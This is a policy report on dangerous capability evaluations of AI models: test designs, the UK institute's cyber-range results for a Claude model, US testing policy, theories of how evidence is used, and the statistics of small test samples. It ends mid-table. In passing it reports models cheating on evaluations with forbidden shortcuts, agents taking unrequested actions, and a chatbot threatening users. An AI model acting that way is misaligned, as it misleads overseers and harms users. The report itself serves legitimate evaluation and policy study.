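# What Dangerous Capability Evaluations Do in Policy Processes

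## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and who uses the results?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. The usual examples are breaking into computer networks and making biological or chemical weapons. AI companies test their own models, and government institutes and a few private organizations test them from outside. The results go to people making decisions, such as whether to release a model, whom to warn about it, or whether to legislate. A result can change a decision, give someone an argument for a position they already held, or make a decision already made look better justified than it was.

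Early proponents wanted the tests to change decisions. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined "frontier" models as highly capable general-purpose models that could turn out to be dangerous. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were enabling a non-expert to design and make new biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, attacking computer systems on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. They proposed that developers assess each model before release and let the assessment determine whether to release it without restrictions, release it with safeguards, or not release it. They did not think any model in use in 2023 had yet reached the level they feared.

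This report refers repeatedly to two government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025. Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (cited in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

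Private organizations also evaluate models. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for deception. Scale AI, which also supplies training data to AI developers, published a test of chemistry risks called DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI. The aim was to help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

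### Capability, tendency and safeguards

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes capability evaluations as concerned with what AI systems can and cannot do. Tests of a model's tendencies instead examine what it does when it has more than one option, such as whether it deceives its user or goes beyond its instructions. Anderljung and colleagues treated these tendencies separately, under "controllability". One finding about tendencies, noted by Stan, is that UK AISI's testers have caught AI agents taking actions that nobody asked them to take.

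Safeguard tests examine the protections a developer puts around a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. If a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to, it has the capability and the safeguard is working. A tester who sees only the refusal may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, so people who test capability often want to do so without the safeguards. Developers may give CAISI model versions with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

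The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model. A company can often fix a weak safeguard before launch, but the capability usually stays in the model, where anyone who later gets past the safeguard can use it.

### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest type of evaluation to run. The model answers questions in a field such as chemistry, and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric written by specialists. Human experts also score some of the answers to check the automatic grader. The UK AI Security Institute uses this method widely, but its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* cautions against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

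Task suites for agents give the model tools and let it work through a job in many steps. In cybersecurity, the standard format is "capture the flag", in which the agent has to find a piece of data (the flag) hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is easy to automate because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't.

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill or a few, while a simulated attack environment, or "cyber range", requires the model to combine many skills across a whole network. The UK's AI Security Institute built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it.

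In an uplift trial, some participants attempt a task with a model's help and others attempt it with existing tools, such as internet search. Uplift is how much better the first group does. The tasks have to be harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Carro and colleagues don't count these trials as capability evaluations, because such studies measure a system's effect on people. UK AISI does count them, and for policy purposes that seems the better choice, since the worry about misuse is about what a person with a model could do.

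In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. They may follow a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal and see how far the model gets. This testing is deeper but narrower than automated testing, and the testers usually try each scenario only once.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) plans to use quick tests to decide when slower, more intensive ones are worth running. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including the write-up. If it finds something worrying, a second round adds manual work and some red-teaming, and takes another week or two. Full red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift trial, can take several weeks. AISI describes this process as an ideal it is working toward, and it is not yet clear how well results from the light round predict results from the more intensive tests.

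### Elicitation and thresholds

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, which simple questions do not reveal. They can reword the prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, break its safeguards, let it run for longer, or build software around it that lets it use the internet, manage files and check its own work. When UK AISI ran its cyber ranges in 2026, it capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the strongest model was still improving when it reached the cap. A score therefore depends partly on the tester's time and budget. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers tune their methods on the tasks they later use for measurement, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

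A threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a company or government says it will act. To set one, the AI Security Institute starts with risk modeling, which means working out the steps someone could take to cause a given harm and which of those steps a model would make easier. It then hopes to choose the capabilities that matter, match a set of tests to each, and say beforehand which results would count as crossing the threshold. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognized that governments have a significant role in setting thresholds. AI companies also write thresholds into their own safety policies.

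### From a test to a decision

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It had suggested that the model was too dangerous for public release. Anthropic gave UK AISI early access, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The firm says the institute was well placed to check Anthropic's claims because it had tested earlier models on the same skills since 2023.

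The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the tests itself and published the results on its website. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

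Several parties could then act. Anthropic could widen or narrow access to the model. Other organizations could follow the write-up's advice to install security updates, control who has access to what, and keep good logs. UK AISI could change its tests, and it announced plans to build ranges with active defenses because undefended ones would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models. The write-up set no threshold, and no score in it obliged anyone to act.

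On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs US agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify. Participating developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose.

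By UK AISI's estimates, thirty days is probably enough for one thorough round of testing, but not much more. The process covers only cyber capabilities, and the order sets up nothing similar for biology or chemistry.

Outsiders see far less of this process than they saw of the British test. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the order gives no public definition of a covered model. The White House finalized the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

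### The users and their choices

The developer uses the results most directly, to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. A government institute decides whether a result calls for deeper testing and how much of the result to publish. UK AISI published its Mythos Preview results in the same season the model came out. CAISI, however, stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and by August 2026 Congress was asking why, as ABC News reported.

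Security agencies decide what to defend first. Under the June order, they also decide which models count as covered and are to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get these models for their own defense where appropriate. Legislators decide whether voluntary testing is enough and how much money to give the testers, often relying on summaries by others. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explained the order to members of Congress five weeks after Trump signed it. Regulators judge whether a company has met a legal duty, mainly in the EU, where the AI Act makes some evaluation compulsory.

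Journalists choose which part of a result to lead with, and most readers take that part to be the result. UK AISI opened its write-up on Mythos Preview by describing the model as a step up over earlier ones. Quinn's article for the technology site Digit, which was also faithful to the write-up, opened instead with the institute's caveat about well-defended systems and concluded that Anthropic's claims were still unsettled.

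### Access by consent

Most government testing of AI models rests on voluntary agreements, and this was still true in early December 2026. The June order expressly rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory license or clearance for new models. CAISI's access comes from agreements with individual companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the center had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the new administration's directives. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent body.)

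Britain's position is weaker because the leading developers are American. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their new models from the British testers until US officials had examined them. A senior US official called this standing policy for every new frontier model (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

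The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

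The newest American commitments began with a White House accord that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on September 29. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. In December the companies agreed to deadlines, including one to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

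## What roles can expert evidence play in policy, and how can they be told apart?

Governments commissioned, cited and ignored expert studies long before anyone tested an AI model. In the 1970s, American social scientists began to study what officials did with this research, and found that officials rarely used it as the researchers had hoped. Most of the terms for describing what happens to an AI evaluation after it is delivered come from that work.

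### Direct use and slow influence

Carol Weiss of Harvard University distinguished seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 paper, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarizes. Most people have problem-solving in mind, where officials who lack information for a decision get it from a study and then decide. Weiss thought this happened occasionally, mostly on small decisions, and called the general expectation "wildly optimistic" because it requires so many conditions. There must be a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information, people with the authority to make it, and someone who has worked out which information is needed. The study must then produce clear, well-supported findings while the decision is still open. The people deciding must understand the findings, which must not conflict with strong political interests.

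A few decisions follow directly from data. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the example of the US census, whose counts determine by formula how many seats each state gets in Congress. When a mandate requires officials to apply research, Weiss calls this "imposed" use. The council regards direct use as the exception, citing an estimate that evidence-based programs received less than 0.2% of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in fiscal 2011.

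Part of the difficulty is that many decisions are not made at a definite moment. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, Weiss described how people in different offices take small steps that each close off some options, until there is a line of action that looks like a decision only in retrospect. She said such a decision "accretes". The people involved don't look for a study because they don't think of themselves as making a choice.

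Weiss nevertheless thought that research had considerable influence, mostly through a slower process she called enlightenment. Ideas from many studies shape what officials and informed members of the public believe, which problems they notice and which options they consider. A run of uplift trials, for example, might lead legislators to stop asking whether a model knows something dangerous and start asking how much it adds to what a search engine already provides. This could happen even if no legislator remembered a particular trial and no trial settled a vote. Weiss also warned that the result could be "endarkenment", because wrong and oversimplified ideas spread the same way.

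### Evidence as argument and as credential

Policymakers have often already taken a position that a new study will not change. Whichever side the research favors then uses it as what Weiss called "grist to the mill." She called this the political model and did not regard it as simply a corruption of research. A finding is more likely to affect the outcome when it has partisans willing to fight for it.

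She kept a separate category, tactical use, for cases where the content of the research hardly matters. An agency may point to research under way to deflect criticism, or gain prestige by working with well-known researchers. It may also fund enough academics that they defend its budget in Congress.

Tactical use helps explain why organizations gather more information than they use and still ask for more, a puzzle Feldman and March raised in 1981. This would be wasteful if information served only to improve decisions, but they argued that using information is also a symbolic act. Commissioning studies and consulting experts makes someone look like a good decision-maker, whatever the studies find.

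Christina Boswell, who studies immigration policy at the University of Edinburgh, built a theory on this idea in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008). She distinguished three functions of knowledge. Its instrumental function is to help an organization do its job better. Its substantiating function is to lend authority to a contested position. Its legitimizing function is to strengthen the organization's own standing, including its claim to money or to responsibility for a subject, because others see it drawing on expertise.

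Boswell also predicted when each use would occur. Organizations the public judges by their results should tend to use knowledge instrumentally, while those judged by their statements and decisions should tend to use it for legitimacy. Either kind may use it to substantiate a position, provided the policy is contested and opponents accept that evidence should help settle the matter.

Her test case was the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 to supply research on immigration and asylum. Its official purpose was instrumental, but it published a study of reception systems for asylum seekers after the relevant EU directive was already in force, and few Commission officials outside the group coordinating the network knew of its studies. Senior officials were more interested in whether the research could support the policies they preferred or get national governments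 used to discussing sensitive subjects. The people running the network kept describing it as an aid to policymaking.

The evidence is fairly thin: nine interviews, ten questionnaires, three meetings and a set of documents. Boswell also chose the department because she expected to find symbolic uses there, so we can learn little from the case about how common they are.

Boswell set out the full theory in a 2009 book, *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*. She returned to it in *The Return of the Expert* (2020), during the Covid pandemic, when British ministers gave daily press conferences alongside scientific and medical advisers. The advisers may well have informed the policy, but their presence also signalled to viewers that the government was competent, and would have done so even on a day when they had nothing new to report.

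### Advocates and honest brokers

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, classified experts rather than evidence in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* explains that an issue advocate tries to narrow the range of choice, often to one preferred outcome, while an honest broker tries to clarify or widen it. His example of a broker is a travel website, which shows customers where they could fly and lets them choose. He also describes a science arbiter, who answers factual questions from decision-makers, and a pure scientist, who stays out of policy and may not really exist.

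Suppose a ministry asks a tester whether a model can break into a certain kind of network, and she finds that it can. If she reports only that finding, she is a science arbiter. If she also sets out what would probably follow from a delay, a restricted release and a full release, she is an honest broker. If she says publicly that the ministry should block the release, she is an issue advocate.

Pielke considers that last role fundamental to a healthy democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert hides a preference behind the appearance of neutral science. The tester would be doing this if she wanted the release blocked, picked the scenario most likely to alarm the ministry, and presented the score as a finding of fact. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he has made this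 charge against the United Nations' climate panel. He thinks committees make better brokers than individuals, because every individual has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy.

### Three roles for an evaluation

These schemes reduce to three roles for AI evaluations. The table uses Weiss's 1979 terms. In her later writing, she also uses "tactical" for citing research for or against a proposal, which counts as advocacy here.

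| Role | What happens | Weiss's term | Boswell's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge production | The result changes or settles a decision, or gradually changes how people see the problem | Problem-solving; enlightenment | Instrumental |
| Advocacy | Someone cites the result for a position they already held | Political | Substantiating |
| Legitimation | The result, or the fact of testing, makes a decision or a body look trustworthy | Tactical | Legitimizing |

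These categories only partly match the roles. Enlightenment changes how people think, so it belongs under knowledge production, but it is not strictly instrumental use because it settles no particular decision. Pielke's types describe people, and only some of the types match a role. An issue advocate uses evidence for advocacy, and a stealth advocate does the same while claiming to produce knowledge.

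Advocacy and legitimation can both be respectable. The National Research Council points out that when one side argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore. A testing body that does careful work also deserves some trust for it. Legitimation becomes a problem when people trust the body more than its testing justifies, or when a promise of more testing becomes a reason to do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that calls for more evidence can delay AI regulation, as they delayed tobacco regulation.

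These roles describe how an evaluation is used, so the tests themselves can't be sorted into real science and public relations. In the same week, a company can change its release plan because of a report, a campaigner can quote it in a speech, and a minister can use it to reassure critics. Anton Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* describes a related "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. Testers report that a model did something alarming under certain conditions. Readers who were already worried quote the alarming behavior, while others quote the conditions.

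The design of a test makes some uses easier than others. A test that finishes after the launch cannot inform the decision to launch, and a vague result is easier for advocates to interpret in their favor. Even so, a company could run a test purely for show, get a result that frightens its own engineers, and change its plans.

### Signs that tell the roles apart

The best way to tell these roles apart is to ask what would have happened if the result had come out the other way. If the evidence was used instrumentally, the decision would have been different. If it was used for advocacy, the advocate would not have mentioned the result, and the other side would probably have quoted it. If it was used to legitimize the decision, the decision and most of the press release would have stayed the same.

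Nobody can rerun events with a different result, so an observer has to look for traces. Six are worth checking.

1. **Did the result come before the decision?** A study cannot have changed a choice that officials had already made. What counts is when the people deciding saw the result, which may be weeks before publication. The date of the announcement can mislead too, if the decision accreted as Weiss described. It may be better to ask when the alternatives dropped out, for instance when a company promised customers a launch date.

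2. **Did the result bear on the options?** Weiss noted that school staff, when asked what information they needed for a decision about curriculum or training, most often answered "student test scores". The scores might have nothing to do with the matter, but everyone in a school cares about them. A capability score can become the same sort of all-purpose answer. If a minister is choosing between two ways of funding a testing institute, a model's success rate on hacking tasks favors neither.

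3. **Who chose the test?** Boswell expected organizations that want support for a position to select their research accordingly. In her case the Commission gave priority to studies of migrant health workers and highly skilled migrants, which could help its side in sensitive or deadlocked discussions. On its own this is a weak sign, because a developer may simply know best where its model is strong. It becomes much stronger if the developer ran ten tests and reported two.

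4. **Would the result have been published had it come out the other way?** Secrecy alone does not count against a use, since a security agency can act on a test that nobody else ever sees. Selective publication does. Casper and colleagues point to Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the incident. The best evidence here is a body's record with dull or embarrassing findings, or a commitment to publish that it made before testing. The problem is an old one in evaluation research. In an interview with the Center for Justice Innovation's *Carol Weiss, Professor of Educational Policy Emerita* (2008), Weiss recalled proposing a journal called *Null* in the early 1970s.

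5. **Did a rule tie the result to an action?** If a company wrote down a threshold in advance, crossed it, and did what it had said it would do, the result very likely mattered. Much depends on the wording, on who decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and on whether the company can rewrite it first. A rule that requires only testing, with no consequence attached to the result, is compatible with pure ritual.

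6. **What happened when a result was unwelcome?** This is probably the most informative sign, because people behave much the same way toward a welcome result in all three roles. D.A.R.E., an American program in which police officers teach schoolchildren to resist drugs, provides a well-documented example. In 1993 the research institute RTI presented preliminary findings that the program did not reduce drug use. D.A.R.E. attacked the study in public and lobbied the National Institute of Justice, which had funded it, to suppress it, according to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001). The program has spread to 43 countries, although more than 30 evaluations have found negligible long-term effects on teenage drug use, according to a publication of the US Bureau of Justice Assistance.

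No single sign is enough to tell which role evidence played. A result can arrive in time to inform a decision and still have no effect on it, and a company can follow its own rule because the rule required what it already wanted to do.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer announces in January that it will restrict its next model's biology functions to vetted laboratories if novices using the model do at least 20% better on a harmless laboratory exercise than novices with only internet search. A government institute, which has promised to publish whatever it finds, designs the trial and runs it in March. The novices with the model do 30% better. In April the company restricts the biology functions and loses a large contract as a result.

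In May, a legislator cites the trial to support a licensing bill she introduced the previous autumn. In June, the technology minister, who decided in February to keep testing voluntary, cites it as proof that the voluntary system works.

The company's use of the result looks instrumental. It had the result before it acted, and the result bore directly on the choice between open and restricted access. Someone else had designed the test, and a rule linked the score to the restriction. The result was unwelcome, and the company acted on it somewhat to its own disadvantage.

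The legislator is using the trial for advocacy, because her bill predates it. If she never mentioned the institute's trial of the previous model, which found no uplift, the case for calling this advocacy is fairly clear. Her argument may still be good, since evidence that a model helps novices is relevant to whether such models need a license.

The minister is using the trial for legitimation. He made his decision a month before it began, and novices' laboratory scores have little bearing on whether testing should be compulsory. A low score would have served him just as well, because he could have said that voluntary testing had shown the model to be safe.

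Now suppose a leaked email shows that the company's insurer had demanded the restriction in February and that the company had agreed. The loss of the contract no longer shows much, and the trial, though unchanged, starts to look like a public justification for a decision the company had already made.

### Mixed and hidden motives

The leaked email illustrates the main objection to classifying how evidence is used, which is that people have several motives at once and do not disclose all of them. The National Research Council reports that scholars generally find typologies of use helpful for thinking but hard to apply. The categories blur together, nobody can observe a user's thinking, and users themselves probably could not say exactly how a piece of research affected them. Boswell adds that symbolic use need not involve any calculation, since an organization may commission studies because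 that is what respectable organizations do.

The D.A.R.E. episode shows how hard it is to tell these roles apart. The National Institute of Justice refused to endorse the RTI study. It said it was following peer reviewers' advice and had not given in to pressure, but outsiders have no way to check this.

But the signs concern conduct, which leaves a record. Whatever the institute's motives, anyone can establish that it withheld its endorsement and that a public health journal published the study in 1994. The same is true of the company in the invented case before the leak. Its executives may have cared mainly about their reputation when they wrote the January policy, but if the trial result then led them to restrict the model, they used the result instrumentally.

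Observers can still misjudge a participant's role if they consider too little of its conduct. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, applied Pielke's types to 2,664 public comments about AI that companies, universities, campaign groups and others sent to US agencies. For comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses. Tran and colleagues concluded that businesses were acting as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers.

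The counts are useful, but they do not fully support the conclusion. A group can cite many sources that all support the same position, and Tran and colleagues themselves describe civil society groups as drawing on whatever supports their position. They also acknowledge that they did not examine the context of each citation and cannot say what effect the commenters intended. Nor do their data show which policy options a comment endorsed, which is what Pielke's distinction depends on.

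The six signs are more closely tied to particular decisions, but people who know what observers look for can fake them, for example by setting a threshold they are confident the model will not reach. Secret testing, as in the classified American process for cyber capabilities, also keeps most of the record from observers.

Enlightenment is the hardest use to detect because it produces no dated decision to compare with an evaluation result. An observer would have to track how legislators and officials described the problem over several years, then separate the influence of evaluations from that of everything else they read and heard.

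## What does an evaluation result establish?

An evaluation can inform a decision only if it is right about the model, and even a careful test leaves more doubt than a reader would infer from its headline number. UK AISI's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates how much doubt can remain, because the institute published its counts and caveats.

### Ten attempts at one network

In The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, the model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. To do this, it has to steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out what compiled programs do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. Mythos Preview finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

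If a model completes an attack in three of ten attempts, its observed success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 7% to 65%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p. The chance of exactly k successes in ten is then C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of ten. If p were 7%, only about 3% of such tests would produce three or more successes, and if p were 65%, about the same share would produce three or fewer.

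Counts this small make rankings unreliable. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. A later post, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

The same post covers a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version finished it in 3 of 10, but these samples alone are too small to show that the newer version is better. If the two versions were equally good, their nine successes in 20 attempts would split 6 to 3, or more unevenly, by chance about 37% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need around 40 attempts per version.

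Other results give better evidence that the newer version is stronger. It finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the version tested earlier had never finished it. The research group Epoch AI, which pools results from several cyber tests, likewise distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger April one. The newer version is very probably better, but the 6 and the 3 alone give little reason to think so.

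The average number of steps completed uses more of the data than the count of completed attacks, since every attempt adds to it. But the steps are not equally hard. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models up to February 2026, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. A human expert would need an estimated 14 hours for the whole attack, and those 22 steps account for only about 6 of them, or 43%. UK AISI's write-up on Mythos Preview puts the estimate for the whole attack at 20 hours.

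### Why a failure proves less than a success

If Mythos Preview had failed all ten attempts, that would not have established that it could not carry out the attack, though many readers would have concluded that it did. A model with success rate p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in four could therefore plausibly fail all ten. To bring the 95% upper limit on the success rate below 1%, a tester would need 299 failures and no successes.

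A model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed for an attacker who keeps trying. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts with the same model would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

Weak elicitation is a deeper problem that more attempts would not remove. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a success sets a lower bound on capability while a failure sets no upper bound. A model that failed might have succeeded with more effort from the testers, who have no principled way of knowing when they have tried enough. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of memory errors in an early benchmark. After a project called Naptime built better software around it, the same model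 exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them over several attempts.

UK AISI's own results support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on The Last Ones with a budget of 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. The extra steps required more spending but no particular skill. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on the software around another model raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot train them further and does not always build custom software for them.

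A success must also be genuine to establish a lower bound on a model's capability. Every model examined in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up solutions online, so AISI staff read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes capability results.

When a model completes even the hardest tasks in a suite, decision-makers learn only a lower bound on its ability. UK AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Only six tasks in its suite take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI had deliberately kept the model's token budget low.

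Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations should not be the main way of making sure AI is safe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. Their argument is strongest for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found. It is weaker for misuse, which, as they concede, depends on what people can get the model to do. If testers are better at this than attackers, their failure to draw out a dangerous ability is evidence that attackers would fail too.

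Testers often have advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safeguards. They lose most of these advantages if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or someone steals them, because attackers can then retrain the model as they like. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current testing is thorough enough in any case, and think testers may never match a well-funded state.

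A test that finds no dangerous capability is still useful for a release decision if the tester states the conditions. It may justify the claim that a capable team with full access, three weeks and a given budget could not get the model to do something, but almost never the claim that the model cannot do it. From the first claim, an official can learn which attackers to stop worrying about for now.

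### From the test to the world

Even if UK AISI ran The Last Ones ten thousand times and knew the success rate exactly, it would know the rate for only one simulated network. In *Testing – One, Two, Three... Testing!* (1993), the sociologist Trevor Pinch argued that every test of a technology relies on projection, meaning that people infer how it will perform in use from how it performs in the test. The inference holds only if the two situations are similar in the ways that matter. Any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others, so someone has to decide which differences count. Pinch saw that decision as partly social. It stands while the relevant people accept it, and a critic can reopen it by pointing to a difference others had overlooked.

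Nuclear missiles, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied, are a clear case. The United States estimated their accuracy by firing them from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics argued that variations in gravity along that route could throw the warheads off. The missiles' defenders replied that they had allowed for this, but nobody could test the missiles on the wartime route to settle the dispute.

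UK AISI disclosed how its test, The Last Ones, differed from a real company network. The test had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. In a real company, an intruder who triggers an alarm may lose access within minutes. UK AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks to which the attacker already has access.

That conclusion is still a projection, though a modest one. Experts built the range with a complete route to the data, which a real network may not have. But other differences make the test understate the risk. A criminal can try thousands of companies and needs to break into only the weakest, so even a 7% success rate could do a lot of damage.

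Better tests can close some of the gap. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes networks with defenses on individual machines. AI systems could alter their attack code to get past these defenses, but they left warning signals, and their results varied widely between runs. This suggests that UK AISI was right to treat the missing defenders as important. In a later post, AISI lists the same features as still missing from its ranges. The technology site The Decoder reports that two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, complete nearly all of The Last Ones.

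The Decoder also notes that a failure on these ranges can have more than one explanation. The model may lack hacking skill, or it may be unable to keep to a plan through a long attack. The difference matters to a policymaker because a human operator could perhaps supply the plan.

### Two measures of help with biology

When people use a model to do something harmful, the projection includes another step, from the information the model can provide to what they manage to do with it. Two studies of novices in biology measured different parts of this step, and their results seem at first to conflict.

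In one UK AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recreating a virus. Some had frontier models and others had only the internet. The group with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. UK AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, and a score below five means something essential is missing. It also tried selected AI-generated protocols in a laboratory to check the scores.

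Odds are not the same as probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 34% of the group with models had done so, a share 3.4 times as large. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, 82% of the group with models would have, a share 1.6 times as large. AISI gives the ratio without the two percentages. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* nevertheless reported that models made success "almost five times more likely", which would be about right only if very few people in the internet group had succeeded.

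Scoring a written protocol is also hard. According to Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink in *Long-Form Tasks*, the institute's automatic grader applies the experts' rubric ten times to each protocol a model writes and takes the median score. On one task, genetically modifying petunias, human experts marked down more than 70% of a small sample of protocols that the grader had called feasible, because it had been too lenient about a single requirement. This does not discredit the 4.7, which concerns a different task and human writers, but it shows how much a score can depend on one line of a rubric. Pencharz and colleagues also thought it unclear whether such scores predict how much a model would help in a laboratory, where people have to work out why an experiment failed.

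In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers). Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without guidance on harmless tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

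Four of the 77 people with access to models finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The difference is not statistically significant. The trial team had registered completion of all three tasks in advance as its main outcome. Other measures from the same trial give a different impression.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
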